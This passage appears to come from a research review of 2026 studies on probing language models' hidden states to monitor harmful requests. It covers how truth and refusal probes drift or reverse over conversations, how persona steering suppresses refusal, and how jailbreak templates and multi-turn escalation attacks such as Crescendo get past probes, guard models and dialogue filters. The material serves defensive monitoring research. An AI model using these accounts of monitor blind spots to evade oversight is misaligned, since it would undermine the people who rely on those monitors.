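The most dramatic failure of a fixed probe concerns truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with yes/no questions. Some were generic questions that should have the same answer in any conversation, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

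The group put each question after a conversation, added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and saved the hidden state at that word. They trained a linear probe on generic questions to recognise factual answers, then summed over a set of questions

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The margin is positive when the probe tends to score the factual answers higher and negative when it tends to score them lower.

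The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model then gives two false answers. With no earlier conversation, the probe separated the answers cleanly. The announcement weakened the separation considerably, and the two false answers reversed it. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

The probe may have learned to identify the answer the model should give rather than the true answer, since the two are the same in ordinary use. On opposite day, the model should give a false answer, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The group therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, so the probe had to learn a direction that identifies factual answers in both settings.

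They then replayed two longer conversations. One was a published exchange with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, a model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin on generic questions held roughly steady in both. On questions about the conversation's own subject, it became negative. The model's answers changed in the same way:

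| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Whether a model is conscious is contested, so the labels in the second row are open to dispute. The questions about chakras have clearer answers, and the reversal was just as obvious for them.

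Gemma had written neither conversation. The result was similar when the group reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming consciousness and the other denying it, the margin swung as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the shift, but the margin did not become positive again.

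Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for science fiction and the model supplied it, a story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. Both contain many false statements, so false text in the context isn't enough to produce a reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the states adapt to the role the model is playing, and they caution against describing this as a change in belief.

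The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model, and lasted through the later layers, so reading a different layer would not have helped. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B, from another family, also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly to be used in the longer test.

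The effect of steering can also reverse. The group fitted another direction, just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the state along this direction produced more "Yes" answers. After the chakras conversation, the same push produced more "No" answers. After the consciousness conversation, it still produced more "Yes" answers, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

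### An integrated context and a broken probe

These reversals are good evidence of integration. The question and the answer word are identical in each comparison and only the earlier conversation differs, so the state at "Yes" must reflect that conversation, including who has been claiming what. Judging integration by the fixed probe's accuracy would wrongly suggest that the long context had damaged the representation.

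It is less clear which kind of drift occurred. The answers' states may have moved along a fixed direction that tracks what the current speaker would assert. Or the direction for truth may have rotated, in which case a probe refitted after the conversation would work again. On opposite day, one direction did work in both settings, so the information about truth had survived and the first probe had used the wrong direction. The main experiments after the longer conversations kept the probe fixed, so they don't show which kind of drift occurred there.

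A probe for harm could fail in the same way if it has learned to detect blunt wording or an upcoming refusal. In an escalating conversation, the request becomes harmful while the wording stays mild and the model stays cooperative.

Given the split between generic and relevant questions, a probe could catch standard harmful requests inserted late in a long conversation but still fail on the subject the conversation has been about. An operator who tested only the standard requests might wrongly conclude that the monitor works at that length. This is an extrapolation, because Lampinen and colleagues tested ethics only on opposite day, used few conversations, and did not study harmful requests. They also took their main measurements after the answer word, so those results don't show whether the representation caused the model's answer.

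### Refusal after one harmless turn

ALTSTEER, a method for making refusals more helpful, provides a small but direct test of how an added turn affects the refusal signal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, compare the state at the final input token with a refusal direction at each of the model's L layers, and average the results:

gate score = (1/L) Σ cos(state at layer l, refusal direction at layer l)

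The method steers the reply only if the score is positive. Kwon and colleagues contrast harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so their direction should depend less on harm itself than that of Arditi and colleagues, who contrasted harmful with harmless prompts.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate fired on 186 of 200 harmful requests (93.0%) when each was given alone, and on 179 (89.5%) when a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply came first. Most of the drop came from one of the two benchmarks, where the rate fell from 94% to 88%. On the other, it fell from 92% to 91%.

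This result is reassuring about ordinary harmless context, but it provides little evidence about escalation. The final message still contained the whole harmful request, so the last state didn't have to combine anything. Kwon and colleagues call the setting minimal. They report only how often the gate fired, so a shift in scores that didn't cross the threshold wouldn't show up.

Lowering every score by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.1, so their tests of other thresholds show how much drift the gate could tolerate. In Llama-3.1, the gate fired on 76.5% of harmful inputs at the standard threshold of zero and on 67.4% at 0.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 80.6% at zero to 59.3% at 0.1 and 1% at 0.2. A fairly small drop in all scores over a long conversation could therefore disable the gate in Qwen, even if the refusal direction did not rotate.

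### More than one way to refuse

A refusal score can also be low because the model is refusing for a different reason than the one the score was built to detect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for their 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs close to perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, a monitor built on refusals of violent requests might register only half the signal when the model declines to give unqualified medical advice.

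Differences between kinds of refusal complicate any test for rotation. If a refusal direction fitted at turn 10 has a cosine of 0.5 with one fitted on single prompts, the conversation may have rotated the direction, or the refusals at turn 10 may be of another kind. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare refusals made for the same reason at different turns.

Adding any of the 11 directions has much the same effect, but the effects of removing them differ more. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or asked for abilities the models lacked. Joad and colleagues traced this pattern to a shared core of internal features, along with others specific to one kind of refusal.

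*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a knowledge-specific direction led a model to explain its refusal by what it didn't know, while adding a safety-specific direction led it to give safety reasons. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together could not capture refusal in general contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

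When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the last prompt token comes too early for a monitor to determine whether the model will refuse, because refusal depends on both the hidden states and reasoning that hasn't been written yet. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models towards compliance on 100 harmful requests that they normally refused. Steering worked less well when the original reasoning stayed in place, and compliant reasoning written under steering influenced the answer even after the steering had stopped.

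### The model's persona

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found seemed to follow the role the model was playing, and refusal can also depend on that role. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona from the contrast between instructions to be compliant and opposite instructions. This direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

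Adding the persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42% of the replies bypassed refusal, while 56% were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 barely restored refusal, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought the rate back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks a refusal signal the model has already computed.

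Their strongest result came from removing the persona direction at layer 20, which restored refusal to 96.8%. But they had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it mostly undid the intervention. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Qwen showed the same contrast, though its refusal rate started at only 69.0%.

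If a conversation can produce the same effect, a probe in an early layer could indicate refusal while the model complies. Zhong and Li did not test this, because they used single prompts and added the persona artificially. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked a persona direction through conversations of up to 15 turns. That direction runs from the average of many acted roles to the model's default assistant character. It is nearly perpendicular to Zhong and Li's compliant direction, so the two studies measure different things.

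In all three models that Lu and colleagues tested, replies stayed near the assistant end of a fixed direction during help with coding and writing. They moved well away from that end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. This doesn't show that earlier turns have no influence, because later messages also reflect the conversation so far.

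Position on the axis also partly predicts harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Keeping the models' states from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The intervention shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the correlation is only moderate. For example, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

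### What happens to refusal in a long escalation

Very few studies have measured the refusal signal at each turn of a long escalating conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the number of turns but measured whether the answer's states looked harmful, rather than refusal. Harmfulness is a poor substitute for refusal, since Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness direction aligns only weakly with the direction for whether an attack succeeds.

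Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *One Word at a Time*. They found that over one to ten steps of an incremental attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the projection of the model's hidden states on a refusal direction fell below its value for the direct request. They reported results from the layer where the attack and the direct request differed most, which probably makes the fall look larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. They also kept the direction fixed, so the fall could reflect a weaker tendency to refuse or a refusal signal that had moved elsewhere.

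*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to a depth of 101 in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal, and found that models gave safe responses less often as the user persisted. The study doesn't attribute this decline to length alone, because the user's messages and the model's replies accumulate together. It measured only the text of the conversations, not the refusal signal.

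## The last position compared with earlier positions and earlier turns, 2026

When a probe on the last position misses harm, a monitor can also read states at earlier tokens of the same prompt or at the end of each earlier turn. Several studies report that this catches many more attacks. One explanation is that the last state lacks information the other states contain. The last state could also hold the information but the probe learned to read it poorly, or the extra states could reveal patterns specific to the program that wrote the test attacks. The most likely explanation depends largely on what each study compared its monitor with.

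### Harmful requests inside jailbreak templates

The most direct comparison comes from Doda, who trained final-token probes on plain requests and found that they missed many requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The full study covers three open models, with 900 wrapped prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects from the XSTest benchmark. The table includes a sequence model that Doda built afterwards to read every token of the user's message.

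| Model | Plain requests caught, final token | Wrapped requests caught, final token | XSTest flagged, final token | Wrapped requests caught, sequence model | XSTest flagged, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The final-token probes also detected at least 96% of plain requests from two other benchmarks, so the templates, rather than unfamiliar requests, caused the drop. A lower threshold would detect more wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged between a quarter and a third of the harmless XSTest prompts.

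These probes reduce the state to 64 numbers before classifying it, so they might discard too much information. When Doda widened this step to 1,024 numbers, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. Probe size is therefore not the main problem. Unsuitable training data could still be the main problem, because the wider probes were trained on the same plain requests, without templates.

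A probe with a 64-number bottleneck responds only to the part of a state that lies along 64 directions. Doda took the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts at the final token, and computed how much of its squared length lay along those directions. The share was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. It was 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, which the probes were trained to detect. A random direction in a state of 4,096 numbers, the size Llama-3.1-8B uses, would average 64/4,096, or about 1.6%.

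Missed jailbreaks therefore differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but the probes detect little of the difference. Another set of 64 directions, those along which the states of the training prompts vary most, contained 11.5% of the difference in Llama and about 30% in the other two models. This suggests that the probes fail to detect information about harm that is present at the last token. However, the jailbreaks also contain a template that the harmless prompts lack, and much of the difference may come from the template instead of the harm.

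### High scores in the middle of a prompt

Doda also ran the same probes at every token. Among the jailbreaks missed at the final token, Doda could locate the original wording of the request in 87 of 250 for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all of the prompts where the request was located, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere inside the request but was below it at the end. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.174. For plain harmful requests, the score stayed high to the end.

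The probes also gave high scores in the middle of harmless prompts, so high scores there don't establish that the model recognised the harm when it read the request and had lost it by the last token. When Doda used the maximum score over all positions, it flagged 100% of both the jailbreaks and the XSTest prompts. In Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as inside the harmful requests.

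A high score at an earlier token is therefore weak evidence of harm. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores elsewhere may mean little. In the Gemini experiments, probes trained on all the tokens of their training prompts gave usable scores at individual tokens. A better control, which Doda did not run, would put harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates and compare the scores within the harmless and harmful requests.

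As with buried harm, the request in these prompts sits in one place, so the result doesn't test whether a state can combine evidence from several places. At most, it shows that local evidence is lost before the readout.

### Scoring the whole sequence of states

Taking the maximum discards the order of the states and all but one score, whereas Doda's sequence model uses the whole sequence of states in order. It first reduces each token's state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis. It then uses two hidden Markov models, one fitted to harmful training prompts and the other to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence switches between a few unobserved modes, here two, each with its own typical values. It assigns a higher probability to sequences that resemble the ones it was fitted to.

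For a prompt with T tokens and reduced states z₁ to z_T, the score is

score = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

The score is above zero when the sequence is more probable under the harmful model. Suppose each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable under the harmful model, given the tokens before it. The whole sequence is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more probable, and the score is log 1.05, about 0.049. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

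With this score, Doda caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. False alarms on XSTest also fell by more than half in all three models. The sequence model had seen no jailbreaks in training either, so reading every token made wrapped requests easier to separate from these harmless prompts.

It is less clear what the sequence model detects. Its score is an average over tokens, so a short request in a long template has little effect on it. If 20 tokens of a request each add 1 to the log ratio and 180 tokens of template each subtract 0.2, the total is −16 and the model classifies the prompt as harmless. The high detection rate therefore suggests that the template's tokens often score as harmful. They might do so because they come after the request and reflect it, or because role play and commands to ignore rules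 resemble harmful prompts in general. In the second case, the model would also flag a harmless question in the same template. XSTest can't rule this out, because its prompts have no templates.

Prompt length is another possible cue. Doda found that longer prompts tended to get higher scores in five of the six combinations of model and test set, with rank correlations from 0.25 to 0.48. These correlations are too weak for the score to be only a measure of length, but they come from comparing prompts of the same kind, while the main comparison is between jailbreaks and much shorter questions. Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool, not as a monitor ready for use.

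### Requiring evidence from several tokens

A monitor can also read every position but ignore isolated high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence*, the April 2026 work on sliding windows described earlier, aims at harmless conversations that use alarming technical terms, such as a biologist's questions about a pathogen. Its probe averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens at a time, then averages the eight highest windows:

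final score = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window averages)

This requires less agreement than it seems to, because the formula allows the windows to overlap. Eight overlapping windows fit into 23 tokens and can all contain the same token. If a token they share scores 80 points above its neighbours, it raises each window's score and the final score by 5 points. The training penalty on uneven scores also discourages such spikes.

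The group left harmful exchanges out of the penalty because evidence of harm can be spread across an exchange, with the request early and the dangerous detail much later. Performance usually fell when the group applied the penalty to harmful exchanges too.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports a 35.55% relative improvement in detection rate over strong existing probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Each part of the method brought a modest gain in tests on chemical weapons, which were scored with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest earlier probe scored 78.93%, averaging the eight highest windows raised this to 80.96%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.68%. Scores varied by more than 2 points between repeated training runs, so the improvement in Llama could be partly noise, although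 the three methods ranked in the same order in Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

All five baseline probes combine scores from many tokens, so the comparison is between ways of pooling and doesn't test the last position. In another of the group's experiments, the probes worked better on the separate outputs of the attention or MLP steps than on the hidden state. In the chemical tests, using MLP outputs improved the score by 6.6% to 12%, depending on the model. The hidden state already includes those outputs in its running sum, so the information was probably there but harder for the probes to find.

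The method still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms. A run of such terms can produce steadily high scores over many tokens, and then agreement between neighbouring scores no longer distinguishes a chemist at work from someone planning an attack.

### Following the state from turn to turn

In a conversation, a monitor can save the state at the end of each user message and study how it changes. Each saved state is itself a last state. Suppose a state consists of one number, and two conversations produce these values:

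| | State after each turn | Last minus first | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady conversation | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restless conversation | 0, 4, −1, 3 | 3 | 13 |

If two conversations have the same first and last states but differ in the total distance between successive states, a monitor that adds up that distance can tell them apart. A probe on the last state can't, and neither can one that uses the difference between the last state and the first. Studies of "trajectories" have used both total distance and measures based only on the endpoints.

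Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, protect the private data held by AI agents. In their main test, an agent has a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent, who may see details of the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. The attacker tries to extract the rest over 20 turns. The method defines an activation velocity, the change in the last-token state from one turn to the next, and trains a linear probe w on these changes. It then adds up the probe's readings:

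drift after turn t = w·(state₁ − state₀) + w·(state₂ − state₁) + … + w·(stateₜ − stateₜ₋₁)

Every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

drift after turn t = w·stateₜ − w·state₀

Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the drift does not retain the full path. It is a linear reading of the last state, corrected for where the conversation began. The correction works like a separate threshold for each conversation, so it could help when different system prompts or private records shift all the scores. If this monitor succeeds, that is still evidence that the last state contains a usable signal.

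In the insurance test with Qwen2.5-32B, the monitor missed no attacks and flagged almost no harmless conversations. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that received the privacy rules, missed 65% of attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. A system of language-model firewalls missed 2.5% of attacks but removed so much information that the agent could not complete any harmless task. These results are good evidence for using a probe trained on the specific privacy rules, but they don't show that tracking changes between turns helps, because neither of the other two systems reads hidden states.

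A small experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. Das and Fioretto trained another probe on the whole displacement from the start of the conversation instead of the individual steps. This probe made no errors on the insurance test but missed two Crescendo attacks. The velocity probe missed no Crescendo attacks but raised one false alarm on the insurance test. With so few errors, the two probes are practically equal, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

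The timing is also evidence against gradual accumulation. In all three models with reported timings, the monitor flagged every insurance attack within the first three of 20 turns. Something in those turns must have distinguished the attacks, perhaps an early question about forbidden details or the style of the attacking model. The probes also flagged attacks from two other methods, Crescendo and GOAT, within five turns at a threshold of zero. But GPT-4o mini wrote both these attacks and the ones used for training, so the probes could be detecting a cue specific to that model in both sets.

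Das and Fioretto also tested mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into questions that are harmless one at a time. They used 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations, with 60% of the data for training. Accuracy in six models passed 80% after three turns and reached a maximum above 90%. These attacks are a much closer test of whether the last state combines harmful meaning from several turns, and the result is encouraging because the drift depends only on that state and the starting one. However, a probe could get the same accuracy by learning which subjects attackers ask about. Ruling that out requires tests in which the same question appears in both a harmful and a harmless context.

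### Measuring how far the states travel

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, uses measures that do depend on the path. The idea is that an attacker has to win trust, change direction and then escalate, and that each move shifts the model's state. Kulkarni calls the result adversarial restlessness. At each user turn, the monitor takes the state at the last token and adds five numbers:

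- the distance from the previous turn's state
- the cosine similarity between the two states
- the total distance travelled so far
- the change in step length since the previous turn
- the average step length

A classifier made of many small decision trees takes the state and these five numbers as input, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. On 797 synthetic conversations, with states from Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the state at each turn caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

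This is a better baseline than NeuroFilter's, because it reads hidden states from the same model and conversations. The 17.6-point gain is real on this data, but it doesn't show that the last state lacked the meaning of the conversation. A state in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, and the training set had only 1,125 conversations. Five well-chosen numbers are much easier to learn from than thousands of unselected ones, so a better method of reading the state might have closed part of the gap. The distance travelled also comes from the monitor's own records, and there is no obvious reason for a model to store how far its activations have moved, even if it represents the meaning of every turn.

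The five numbers can also reveal the length of the conversation. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs because it introduced a bias related to length. But the average step is the total distance divided by the number of steps, so

total distance ÷ average step = turn number − 1

The classifier can approximately reconstruct what Kulkarni removed. In the synthetic attacks, the openly harmful turns came on average about 81% of the way through the conversation, so knowing the turn number would help find them. Turn number can't account for the whole result unless the harmless conversations were shorter, because their late turns would otherwise trigger false alarms.

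The five numbers were a poor monitor without the state. They caught 89.6% of the synthetic attacks, and in tests across models they caught 87–93% but flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations. A threshold on total distance caught nearly every attack and flagged 29–62% of harmless conversations. The state evidently moves in harmless conversations too, and the classifier needs its content to distinguish harmful movements from harmless ones.

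### From synthetic attacks to real conversations

Qwen3-235B generated both the synthetic attacks and the harmless conversations, with instructions to make the attacks shift gradually from harmless to harmful. When Kulkarni applied a classifier trained only on this data to real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 99.1% of the harmless ones. The classifier had learned a boundary that worked only among conversations generated by Qwen3-235B.

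Kulkarni then trained on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real ones and attacks from SafeDialBench, another benchmark. On new conversations from the same three sources, detection was between 85.3% and 89.4% in four models, with 2.4% to 4.0% false alarms. The totals hide large differences between the sources:

| Source of test conversations | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
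| Synthetic | 89.2–95.5% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Real (LMSYS) | 52.3–58.3% | 4.9–6.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 99.5–100% | none in the set |

SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so a classifier can get a perfect score on it by recognising the benchmark's style. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of training, the classifiers detected none of its attacks. When trained without the real conversations, they flagged every one of them, harmful or not. If the classifiers had learned a general signature of attack, it would have carried over at least partly to the omitted data, so these failures strongly suggest that they relied on cues specific to each source.

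The classifiers also missed more attacks in longer real conversations. They caught 53–58% of attacks in conversations of up to ten turns, but only 31–42% in those with more than 20. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless conversations also accumulate distance, which makes attacks stand out less.

The labels on the training examples mattered even more than the five numbers. Each of Kulkarni's synthetic turns was labelled harmless, pivoting towards harm, or openly harmful. With these labels, the false alarm rate on synthetic data was between 0.5% and 2%. It rose to 50–59% when every turn took the label of its whole conversation, because those labels trained the classifier to treat ordinary opening questions as attacks. A monitor that performs poorly on last states may have been trained on whole-conversation labels.

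In a separate set of attacks with a longer pivoting phase (6.7 turns on average), the monitors flagged 66–83% before the first openly harmful turn. This early detection would be useful in practice, and it suggests that the states reflect a change of direction before any explicit request. But the generator had instructions to make the pivoting turns increasingly test the boundaries, and it may have done so in a recognisable way.

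### A barrier over the dialogue

BarrierSteer, described earlier, places a learned boundary around a model's safe hidden states while it writes. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the same idea from control engineering to whole conversations. Their states are not the chatbot's activations. A separate, much smaller model turns each user message into a vector, and a neural network f updates a summary of the dialogue:

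dialogue state after turn k = f(dialogue state after turn k − 1, vector for message k)

During training, another network predicts the chatbot's reply from this state, which favors states that keep information relevant to the reply. But in use, the update receives only the user's messages, so it misses the chatbot's replies that Crescendo builds on.

A safety predictor h then takes the previous dialogue state and the new message. It outputs the probability that the reply will be unsafe minus the probability of the likeliest safe rating. The filter blocks the message if

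h(previous state, new message) + η ≥ 0

where η is a safety margin. The barrier function itself is the highest value of the left-hand side over every message the user might reasonably send next. Hu and colleagues prove that if the barrier is negative at every turn, and would stay negative after the worst possible next message, no message from that set can produce an unsafe reply.

The proof assumes that the predictor's outputs are correct and requires taking a maximum over all reasonable messages, which nobody can list. In training, the group assumes that messages from known attack methods are the worst cases. In use, the filter is a trained classifier with a memory that checks only the message that arrives, so the proof's guarantee depends on how well these assumptions hold.

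The filter reduced the success of all three attacks that the group tested on Llama-3-8B, but the stricter setting was costly:

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Crescendo success | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Opposite-day success | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.65% |

The loss of nearly 20 points on MMLU comes from the filter blocking ordinary exam questions. In one example, a difference of only 0.0011 separates a blocked request from one that passes. A user asks about heist films for five turns and then requests a hypothetical plan for a robbery. The request scores 0.0002, so the filter blocks it. A replacement question about a film scene scores −0.0009 and passes, but the filter would block it too if η were 0.001.

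The group compared the filter with a safety prompt, with fine-tuning and, on single prompts only, with guard models. It did not compare the filter with a classifier of similar size that reads either the latest message alone or a single vector for the whole transcript. Without that baseline, the results don't establish how much the dialogue state adds. A hint comes from an experiment in which the group removed the part of training that looks one turn ahead. ActorAttack's success against Llama rose from 12.0% to 24.5%, while Crescendo's rose only from 36.0% to 38.5%.

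### An outside test and a model that reasons about the conversation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the barrier against seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered the average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the effect varied widely by attack. Success fell from 45.0% to 7.5% for ActorAttack and from 86.7% to 7.5% for ICON, but stayed at 85.8% for X-Teaming and 87.4% for Chain-of-Attacks. Prior training on an attack doesn't obviously explain the differences, since Hu and colleagues had trained the barrier on Crescendo, which still succeeded 60.0% of the time, while ICON was a newer attack. The barrier probably responds to features of particular attack styles more than to a general movement towards harm.

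As a defence, Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a short analysis before each reply, listing signs of manipulation and scoring both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation. The average attack success rate fell to 14.5%, and the model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. During attacks, the model flagged at least one sign of manipulation in its analysis at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, it flagged almost none at any turn.

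Five of the seven attack methods also supplied training conversations, but the other two had success rates of only 20.0% and 19.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to use evidence from earlier turns that other monitors miss. During attacks it writes an analysis averaging 521 tokens, so it may combine the evidence only while writing, after the last input position.

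## Harm that exists only in the combination of parts, 2026

The man asking about the clinic sends only messages that anyone might send. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls such messages "contextually harmful". Given any one of them alone, the probability of harmful intent is close to zero. Combined harm is therefore the strictest test of integration, but a monitor can pass it without integrating anything if it learns which subjects attackers bring up. To be good evidence, the test also needs harmless conversations that contain much the same parts.

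### What pooling can do without attention

Take two passages, A and B, that are harmful together and harmless apart. Repeating a harmless passage does no harm, so the inputs (A, A) and (B, B) are harmless, and only (A, B) should trigger a monitor. Suppose a probe gives each token a score that depends on that token alone. If a and b are the average scores of A's and B's tokens, and λ is the share of the tokens that belong to A, then

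mean score of (A, B) = λa + (1 − λ)b ≤ max(a, b)

The mean score is a for (A, A) and b for (B, B), so if the mean for (A, B) passes the threshold, at least one of the harmless inputs passes it too. The same is true of the maximum, because the highest score in (A, B) comes from either A or B and so also appears in (A, A) or (B, B).

Adding up the scores doesn't help. If passages A and B each score 3 and the threshold is 5, the sum flags (A, B) but neither passage alone. However, it also flags (A, A), because it measures only the total score, not how the passages combine.

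In a real transformer, a token's state depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a pooled probe passes text A and text B separately but flags A followed by B. With causal attention, A's states are the same whether or not B follows, so A's tokens can't have pushed the score over the threshold. B's tokens must score higher after A than they do alone, and only attention can cause that. This doesn't prove that the model has recognised the harm, because A's subject, or any earlier text, might raise the scores of what follows.

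The per-token score doesn't have to be linear for the proof to work, but each token must yield a single number before pooling. A probe can escape the proof by pooling whole vectors and then applying a nonlinear function, or by taking the maximum of each entry separately. Suppose every token in A has the state (1, 0) and every token in B has the state (0, 1):

| Input | Mean vector | Product of its entries | Maximum of each entry | Sum of the maxima |
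|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (B, B) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (A, B) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 2 |

Both methods identify (A, B) without relying on attention. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini could do the same, because they add up the outputs of several heads, and one head could respond to A and another to B.

However, these methods detect only that both passages are present. "The order keeps him away from her" and "The order keeps her away from him" contain the same words, so they produce the same collection of states if each word is encoded without context. Any pooling method that ignores word order then gives both sentences the same result, however complex the readout. In the clinic conversation, the difference between these sentences might determine whether the user is the man under the court order or the nurse it protects.

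### When neither part predicts the answer

Even when attention has brought both parts into one state, a linear probe can still fail. Suppose one rule requires companies to delete customer records within 90 days, and another requires them to keep records for at least a year. One company kept its records for 400 days, and another deleted them after 60. The first company breaks the first rule and the second company breaks the second, while the other two pairings are lawful. If the rule adds r to a probe's score and the company's conduct adds s, then

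(r₁ + s₁) + (r₂ + s₂) = (r₁ + s₂) + (r₂ + s₁)

The two violations on the left have the same total as the two lawful cases on the right, so no threshold can separate the violations from the lawful cases. An attention head can copy the rule and the conduct into the last state, but a linear probe will fail if the state merely adds them together. For the probe to work, an MLP first has to compute a feature that depends on the combination of rule and conduct.

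*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* includes a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios in this way. Step-by-step reasoning solved the benchmark, but none of the fast detectors it tested did, including a probe on the final token. In other tests, deleting or replacing the rule did not change the accuracy of any guard model or probe. One guard model that receives the rule could locate the relevant clause, citing its position correctly 91–95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when a permissive clause replaced it.

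Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether hidden states contain the combination. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 never receive the rule. The probe's direction came from ordinary compliance data, where the scenario alone is often enough to predict the answer. On four of seven public benchmarks, a word-counting model that ignored the rule did so well that the benchmarks couldn't test whether a detector uses it. A probe can fit such data without learning the combination, even if the hidden state contains it.

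### Same topic, different request

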